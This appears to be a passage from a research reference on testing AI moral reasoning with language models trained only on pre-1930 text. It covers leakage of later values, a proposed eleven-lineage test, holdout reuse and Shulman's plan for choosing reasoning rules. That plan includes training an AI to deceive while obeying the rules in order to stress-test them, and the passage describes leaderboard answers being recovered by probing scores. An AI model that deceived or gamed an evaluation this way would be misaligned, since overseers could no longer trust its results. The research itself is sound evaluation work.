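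A common test for leakage measures *surprisal*, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a model. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from The New York Times. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* reports a similar rise for TypewriterLM, while a modern model showed none.

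The same paper also tested several historical models directly on 1,744 events. The instruction-tuned talkie showed some real knowledge of 53.3 per cent of events from before its end date and 0.9 per cent of later ones, or about nine out of 1,025. The two instruction-tuned versions of TypewriterLM each showed such knowledge of just over 20 per cent of the earlier events, and of 0.3 and 0.6 per cent of the later ones. TimeCapsuleLLM, with an end date of 1875, showed no knowledge of later events, but this means very little because it showed knowledge of only about two of the 394 earlier ones. The comparison did not include Ranke-4B.

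Liu's experience suggests that such tests can miss a lot. Open collections of classical Chinese rarely include the date a book was written, so for a first model Liu dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. The program matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave this model the names of the emperors' reigns up to 1840, it continued with the next one, which began in 1851.

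Liu then rebuilt the collection book by book and searched it for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used. The search found at least four books that were probably too late, prefaces from as late as 1921, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor of a medical classic. None of the tests on the new model detected this material. The surprisal test mainly responds to large bodies of text. When Liu added 2.7 per cent more text, consisting of later court records and other books, to the training data of a smaller model, its extra surprisal on events after 1840 fell by about half. The test also placed the actual boundary of Lüshi-1840 nearer 1820, because the court records in the model's training data ended there.

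Kocur searched the Polish texts for anachronistic words. He removed all 331 documents that contained "Hitler", but he could not use "Stalin" to detect later texts because it was already a surname in the press by 1914. A later date did not always mean that a text was modern either. For example, one loan from 1908 was due to be fully repaid in 1968. In a group of texts that he checked separately, he found 13 modern editions that he could not have identified from the dates in the archive's records.

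Kocur removed 3,733 documents but estimates that later writing from one source still makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the collection. That is roughly 3 to 26 million tokens, many of them in translations, and a few million tokens could contain plenty of later moral opinion. A translator working in the 1930s could soften a passage about women or servants without using any word that a search would catch.

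*A Language Model from 1913* acknowledges that its tests may miss leaked social values, because researchers would have to draw out and judge specific answers to find them. Low leakage of facts is encouraging, but later values may still have leaked. For example, a modern introduction to a slave's autobiography may mention no event after 1850 and still make it clear that slavery was evil.

### Modern judges

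A model trained only on old text continues whatever text it is given. To make it answer questions, developers train it further, a step called *post-training*. This can introduce modern values even if the original text contained none.

Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge talkie's answers to many requests, and trained talkie to write more of the kind of answer that Claude judged better. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

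Suppose talkie gives two answers to a question about whether married women should have jobs. One is a firm no, which many writers in 1930 would have given, and the other carefully describes both sides. The developers have Claude judge only how well each answer follows the instruction, but it may still rate the second higher. If it does so across thousands of questions, the training will make talkie more balanced and perhaps more liberal, even though the text contains no modern facts. In a test with delayed labels, talkie's answers might then match the later verdict because Claude, which was trained on text that includes that verdict, had shaped them.

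Nobody seems to have measured how far feedback from a modern model shifted talkie's moral views toward the present. Its style certainly changed, since after this training the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists common on websites. Levine and colleagues accept that such feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. The change of style could matter, because Betley and colleagues found that a few hundred old bird names can make a modern model answer like someone from the nineteenth century. Modern habits of writing could plausibly pull an old model toward the present in a similar way.

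Post-training had little effect on knowledge of later events. The share of earlier events that talkie showed some knowledge of rose from 8.8 to 53.3 per cent, while the share of later events rose only from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent. Post-training therefore probably helped talkie express what was already in the text it had been trained on, rather than teaching it many new facts. But the figures for later events represent only about three events before post-training and nine after, and the comparison doesn't measure values.

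The method used for TypewriterLM was stricter. The answers came from texts written before 1913, and a program rejected any answer containing a word that was not in the source passage, apart from common words such as "the" and "this". This keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern models still ranked and filtered the examples, and Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000. The filtering could have removed harsh passages about race or women. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use historical models to rank and filter examples, which would avoid modern preferences if those models become good enough to recognise a useful answer.

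### No test of moral foresight yet

None of the five models trained from scratch appears to have been scored on whether it anticipates a later moral change. Their makers have mostly tested the models' knowledge, their language and the probability they assign to events. Levine and colleagues also gave talkie examples of computer programs, and it wrote a few very simple ones even though its training text contained nothing about programming. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, but report no similar test for moral ideas. *Time Machine Experiments* asked people to guess the model's verdicts rather than asking the model to predict moral change. ProgressGym's Predict task comes closest to such a test, but its models had already been trained on text about the future they were supposed to predict.

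The late end dates of the training text also limit the number of cases. Of the 20 usable transitions in the table of candidates, only eight were unfinished in 1913 and six at the end of 1930, not counting the last years of footbinding. Those six are colonial rule, legal segregation, homosexuality, the beating of children, the death penalty and medical paternalism. The facts that have leaked into talkie come from the same decades as these transitions. A model whose training text ended in 1750 could be asked about many more transitions, but it would have far less text to learn from. TypewriterLM's training text, for example, starts in 1700 but comes mostly from the nineteenth century.

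Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A model that capable would help a good deal, since a weak model that defends segregation may have failed to follow the arguments. But training on more historical text would not add any moral transitions after 1930.

### Other languages

The English models' training texts overlap heavily. About 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard's library, and talkie's makers drew on some of the same digitisation work. If both models condemned colonial rule, a developer could not count this as two independent judgements. Ranke-4B's five versions presumably share most of their text too, because any text from before the 1913 cutoff is also from before the 1946 cutoff.

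A Polish model will have been trained on different newspapers, but the debates in them were often the same European ones. Austria-Hungary accounts for 62 per cent of Kocur's scanned documents and the Russian Empire for 23 per cent. Austria ended the forced labour of peasants in its Polish lands in 1848, and Russia did so in 1864. Both reforms could supply new arguments about serfdom, but they were imposed by imperial governments and belong to a lineage that Russian serfdom already represents. Scanning also damaged some of the text. In nine of 20 passages that Kocur checked by hand, errors such as mixing two newspaper columns were so bad that he couldn't tell what the page had said.

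Chinese text is more promising because Chinese writers developed moral arguments with much less European influence. Researchers could train a model on Chinese text from before 1840, decades before missionaries founded the first society against footbinding, and ask it about the practice. If its answers opposed footbinding with arguments like Che Ruoshui's, that would be much better evidence of independent moral reasoning than another English model's view of slavery. However, footbinding is already one of the twelve lineages, so this result would strengthen an existing case rather than add a thirteenth.

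Lüshi-1840 is not suited to this task. It only continues text and has no version that follows instructions. On a multiple-choice test about ancient Chinese, with questions in modern Chinese, it scored 34.1 per cent, where guessing would score 25. Its training text is also largely official histories, commentaries on the classics and religious works, so it may contain few critics of everyday customs.

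To gain a new lineage, a developer needs a transition that European reformers did not influence, a written argument about it, and a model that can read the language. Japan may offer some such transitions. In 1663 its military government banned the custom by which retainers killed themselves to follow a dead lord, and this could be a separate case if enough of the argument survives on both sides. Historians would have to establish that first, since a developer could not learn which verdicts changed or why from a larger Japanese corpus alone. As for models, Liu mentions two Japanese historical ones released without papers, one of which is meant to have a training cutoff of 1868.

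## Using the cases as a test, and proposals to get more from them

Historians may find more lineages, but a developer who wants to test a model soon has about twelve. The developer can easily waste these by adjusting the model on cases closely linked to the test cases, so a good test design keeps some lineages completely unused until the end.

### A test with eleven lineages

The following design is this reference's own:

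1. Before running any model, write down each question with its date and place, the documents the model may read, the right answer and the pass mark.
2. Use the two largest lineages (criminal justice, and abolition with its offshoots) for development, along with Prohibition and the solitary penitentiary, which shared campaigners with them. Keep the other ten lineages for the test.
3. Add the other two failed reforms to the test. Eugenic sterilisation makes an eleventh lineage, and the Canadian residential schools join the lineage of race and empire.
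4. Give one mark per lineage, and only if the model gets every question in it right.
5. Let each finished method take the test once, and publish how many methods have taken it.

Shulman gave a good reason for the first step in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Perhaps half of the results published in prestigious scientific journals hold up when other researchers repeat the study. The rest often fail because the original researchers chose how to present their data after seeing it. Results hold up much better when a journal accepts a study based on its plan. A developer who words the question about sterilisation after reading a model's answers could make the same mistake as the original researchers.

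The fourth step groups errors by lineage, so three right answers about race and empire don't count as three separate successes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do something similar with forecasts in *AlphaBet*. They trained a model on 1,028 events and asked about most of them on several dates, which made 3,965 tasks. To estimate the uncertainty of their main test scores, they repeatedly drew random samples of whole events, keeping all the forecasts about each event together.

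If the pass mark is ten out of eleven, the two cruder shortcuts fail. A model that always sides with the critics of custom gets nine lineages right, because it supports sterilisation in 1906 and the residential schools in the 1880s. A model that condemns every practice gets eight right, because it also condemns lending at interest, dissection and homosexuality. But a model that applies one simple principle, such as "condemn whatever badly hurts people", might well pass, and we couldn't tell from its verdicts alone whether it had weighed any arguments.

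The table shows the chance of passing for methods that are right 90, 70 or 50 per cent of the time, assuming the cases are independent.

| Pass mark | Right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 59% | 17% | 3% |
| 10 out of 11 | 70% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 18 out of 20 | 68% | 4% | 0.02% |
| 34 out of 40 | 90% | 2% | under 0.001% |

Eleven lineages are enough to catch a method that guesses, but not to separate a good method from a mediocre one with much confidence, since the good one fails three times in ten and the mediocre one passes one time in nine. Forty independent cases would separate them well, but the historical record doesn't contain that many.

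A current model could also pass by remembering how each debate ended, so the test needs historical models. For a model like talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, only five of the eleven lineages still have an open question: race and empire, homosexuality, the beating of children, medical paternalism, and sterilisation in a state such as Georgia, which didn't adopt it until 1937. With only those five, the developer is back in the first row of the table.

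### Reusing a small test

If 32 methods guess at random on five yes-or-no cases, on average one will get all five right. Mediocre methods can also pass the eleven-lineage test by luck. If three methods that are each right 70 per cent of the time are tested, and their errors are independent, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one passes. With ten such methods, the chance is 70 per cent.

The problem gets worse if developers see their scores and try again. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes how a competitor can do well on a public leaderboard using only the scores it returns, not the training data. On a test of eleven yes-or-no questions, a developer could answer "yes" to everything and then change one answer at a time. If the score rises, the new answer is right. After at most twelve attempts, the developer knows every answer without the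 model having done any moral reasoning.

One remedy is to split the test into pieces and use each piece once, which is valid but uses up cases quickly. An eleven-lineage test split three ways has only three or four lineages in each piece, and a method that is right 70 per cent of the time would get all four right 24 per cent of the time.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a cleverer remedy, a program called Thresholdout that compares a method's score on the development cases with its score on the hidden ones. If the two scores are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added. Each noisy score uses up part of a fixed budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out.

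Thresholdout was designed for large tests. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad methods it can handle grows only with the square of the test's size, so with eleven cases it could handle about one eight-thousandth as many as with 1,000. One lineage out of eleven also changes a method's score by nine percentage points, and if the noise Thresholdout adds is large enough to hide that change, it would also hide much of the difference between a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and one that is right 70 per cent. For a test this small, it is simpler to announce only whether a method passed and to retire the test after two or three uses.

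### Scoring the arguments

The fifty-year debate over British slavery provides far more than one yes-or-no answer to test a model on. Planters, campaigners and formerly enslaved people made hundreds of arguments, and a developer could score a model on how well it handles them. A model that condemned slavery for a bad reason would then lose marks, which can't be ensured by checking only whether it agrees with the eventual verdict.

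*MoReBench* (2025) shows how this kind of scoring can work, though with modern dilemmas. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. A criterion might require an answer to identify everyone affected, or to explain how two conflicting duties were weighed. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a language model judges whether an answer meets it.

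The researchers also checked whether the criteria favour one side. For 30 cases, experts wrote high-quality arguments for one conclusion, and other experts wrote equally careful arguments for the opposite. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. Thirty cases can't rule out a small bias, but the criteria seem to measure something other than agreement with the conclusion.

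If a developer wrote 23 criteria for one debate from each of the twelve lineages, they would have 276 labels. With a correlation of 0.3 between criteria in the same debate, and none between debates, those labels would be worth about 36 independent ones. This is a gain, but the new information comes from the people who write the criteria. The outcome of a debate doesn't show which individual arguments were good, because the winning side made bad ones too. For example, some British abolitionists predicted that free workers would produce sugar more cheaply than slaves, but Jamaica's output fell sharply after emancipation.

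The scores also depend heavily on how experts word the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44 per cent of the human-written sets of criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. They also asked models to write criteria. Those written by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the experts had listed, while the same models' ordinary answers met only 68 to 72 per cent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify more of the moral considerations than appear in their answers.

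That conclusion is plausible, but a model with only 3 billion parameters scored 81 per cent on the same measure. Either very small models are nearly as good as the best ones at spotting moral considerations, or a long list of criteria matches the experts' list too easily.

One way to make argument scores depend less on the graders' own moral views is to separate out the parts of an argument that someone can check. Whether free labour produced cheaper sugar is a factual question, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a logical one. Only the remaining moral weighing needs an expert's judgement.

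The second is to grade skill instead of agreement, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes in his "escalating ladder". Philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, developers use the grades to improve the AIs, and the improved AIs grade the next generation. This assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, said this was not at all obvious. The assumption probably holds for a few steps, because many people can follow a proof they could never have found. But later AIs could inherit errors from the first grading, and no later stage would include an outside check for them.

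### Invented societies

A developer can also make up cases. For example, the model might have to judge a custom on an imaginary island where creditors may take a debtor's eldest child as an unpaid servant for seven years, and reformers want to end the practice. No book records how the argument ended, so the model can't pass by remembering the outcome. The developer can also write as many cases as necessary in which the reformers are wrong, which are rare in history.

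The main advantage is that the developer could control whether the practice hurts anyone, whether that person agreed to it, and whether it is customary, which gives eight versions of each story. If a model's verdict changes whenever the custom changes but not when the harm does, the model is following custom. Fifty stories would give 400 cases, enough to detect this pattern reliably.

The stories provide much less information about right answers than 400 cases would, though. Someone has to decide that taking the child is wrong, and if that person applies the same principle to all fifty stories, the model gets one principle fifty times. The stories give new information about how the model reasons, but their moral verdicts contain only what the person who wrote them already believed.

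There is some evidence that training on artificial problems can teach skills that carry over to other tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Models trained only on its games improved little at the games but got better at algebra (by 21.8 per cent) and at another group of tasks labelled cognition (by 13.1 per cent). Transfer isn't guaranteed, however. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), training on other subjects helped most with mathematics, code and science, and much less with logic puzzles, simulations and tables, which the models had seen less of in their original training.

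Moral argument is common in ordinary text, so it might benefit if the same pattern holds. But in both projects, a program could check the answers to the new tasks. If training on invented societies changed a model's answers about real ones, no program could check whether the new answers were better.

A defender of invented cases can reply that many moral judgements are not seriously in doubt. Hardly anyone thinks the islanders may take the child, and a model that gets such cases wrong has a fault worth fixing. This is a good reason to use invented cases to find faults, but it helps little with the disputed questions on which people wanted moral guidance from AI.

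### Verdicts from science, law and forecasting

Moral verdicts take decades, but the outcomes of elections, trials and company mergers are often known within weeks. Since 2025 several groups have used such events to train models by reinforcement learning. The procedure is like the one for delayed labels, except that the model makes a forecast and its reward depends on what happened.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about the news. They measured its forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the original model scored 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50 per cent. After training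 it scored 0.179 and beat a related model about seven times its size.

Other groups have found similar gains. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions and trained a much smaller model on them. The model became better *calibrated* (its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right), and this carried over to factual and scientific tests unrelated to forecasting. In *FutureWorld* (2026), eight days of training on live events improved forecasts on most topics and answers in formats the models had not trained on.

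These projects also contain practical lessons for moral history:

- Chandak and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions for most of their training because bad reasoning gets half of them right. They asked instead for a name, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine. A developer could similarly ask a model placed in 1750 which accepted practices later generations would condemn.
- Some of their automatically written questions gave away the answer. When they trained a model without fixing this, its forecasts got worse.
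- Ye and colleagues got better results by asking about each event on several dates than on one. A developer could ask about slavery from 1700, 1750 and 1780, which might help in training even though it adds no new case.

This approach adds thousands of outcomes that are much less closely linked to one another than moral transitions are. Scientific disputes could add outcomes that take longer to settle, including many in which challengers to the accepted view were wrong. Most geologists rejected continental drift when Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912 but accepted it in the 1960s. Most physicists rejected cold fusion soon after two chemists announced it in 1989, and they still do. A model that always sides with the challenger would do badly on a fair sample of scientific disputes.

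Court decisions look closer to morality, and Turtel and colleagues mention them as a possible source of outcomes. But the more moral a legal question is, the more likely it is to belong to an existing lineage. The US Supreme Court upheld a state law against sodomy in 1986 and overruled that decision in 2003. This is a clear delayed verdict, but it belongs to the same lineage as other changes in the treatment of homosexuality. A patent dispute would be more independent but would provide little information about ethics.

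All these outcomes are facts about what happened, and a model can correctly forecast that slavery will continue without judging whether it is wrong. The best reply to this objection is that moral mistakes often rest on factual ones, as they did in the witch trials, so a model with better judgement about facts should make fewer moral mistakes. That seems right for mistakes of that kind, but better factual judgement wouldn't help with someone like the planter who knew exactly how much his slaves suffered and didn't care.

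More outcomes would also make it possible to measure calibration, which can't be done with moral history alone because eleven lineages are far too few. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that forecasts of 70 per cent are calibrated only over many events, and that about 30 per cent of those events should turn out the other way.

### Shulman's plan for choosing reasoning rules

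Shulman's main proposal, choosing how an AI reasons by its results on questions with known answers, doesn't need moral verdicts at all until the end. As he described it to 80,000 Hours, the plan goes roughly like this:

1. Write down rules of good reasoning in ordinary language. One might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if the political sides were swapped. Another might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data.
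2. Have AIs follow different sets of rules, with another AI checking that they comply.
3. Compare how well the sets do on questions with known answers.
4. Keep a set that is as small and simple as possible, so that nobody can hide the answers to particular questions in it.
5. Train an AI to deceive while obeying the rules, and strengthen them until it fails.
6. Apply the rules to harder questions.

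Bentham's Bulldog calls this "the Carl plan" and thinks it is arguably the most promising route to AI that can do philosophy. In his version, the AIs differ in things like how much weight they give to intuitions and simplicity. He also suggests combining the conclusions of several of the best sets of rules instead of trusting one.

The plan's great advantage is that the developer can choose among sets of rules using plentiful data, though it adds no information about which moral views are right. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 independent questions to pick the best of 1,000 sets of rules. By the earlier formula for methods that make mistakes, the chosen set's true error rate on such questions is probably at most 2.2 percentage points above its observed rate. With 20 cases, the margin was about 50 points. The developer could then run the eleven-lineage test once, on the chosen set alone, without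 having to allow for the chance that one of 1,000 candidates would do well by luck.

The most important question is whether good reasoning about checkable questions carries over to ethics, and the evidence so far is mixed. *MoReBench* compared models' scores for moral reasoning with their scores on tests of mathematics, code, general knowledge and user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22, which the researchers call negligible. This is some evidence against easy transfer, but it isn't strong, because the comparison covered 14 models, and with so few even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance. Zhu and Lazar's results also suggest that the moral scores partly reflect how the experts wrote the criteria.

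In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies were rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Others held open-ended conversations and were rewarded by a second model trained on human preferences.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
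|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, reward for correct answers | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, reward from a preference model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on checkable answers clearly improved open-ended conversation, but by less than half as much as training on conversation did. This is weaker evidence against Shulman's plan than it appears, for two reasons. First, a language model judged the conversations, so the second column measures which answers that model preferred, and a moral argument can be correct without being preferred. Second, Yin and colleagues trained models on answers, whereas Shulman proposes choosing explicit rules by their results. A direct test of his plan would compare several sets of rules in the same model, first on checkable questions and then on moral ones.

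Bentham's Bulldog himself raises the main objection, which is that good moral reasoning may depend on starting with the right intuitions, while good reasoning about physics may mostly involve finding simple theories that fit the data. Two AIs could follow the same excellent rules and reason consistently to opposite conclusions if one started from the belief that animal suffering matters and the other from the belief that it doesn't. He replies that if an AI with the best methods from every checkable field still can't get ethics right, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that an AI had got it right.

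A reader at Forethought thought this was too hasty, because if ethics differs from physics in known ways, people can adjust for the differences by careful argument instead of extending whatever worked elsewhere. Someone replied by suggesting that the AI also be required to get the right answers in unverifiable fields wherever people are confident of them. The reader agreed this would be better, but asked how people should decide which answers are right.

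The historical cases are one possible source of those confident answers. The case of slavery could show that a set of rules works well in physics but fails badly in ethics, for example because it counts only the interests of the powerful as evidence. One such failure would be enough to reject the rules, or at least to re-examine the starting beliefs closely, so forty independent cases wouldn't be needed. A pass would provide much weaker support, especially on questions where the right starting intuition is itself in dispute.
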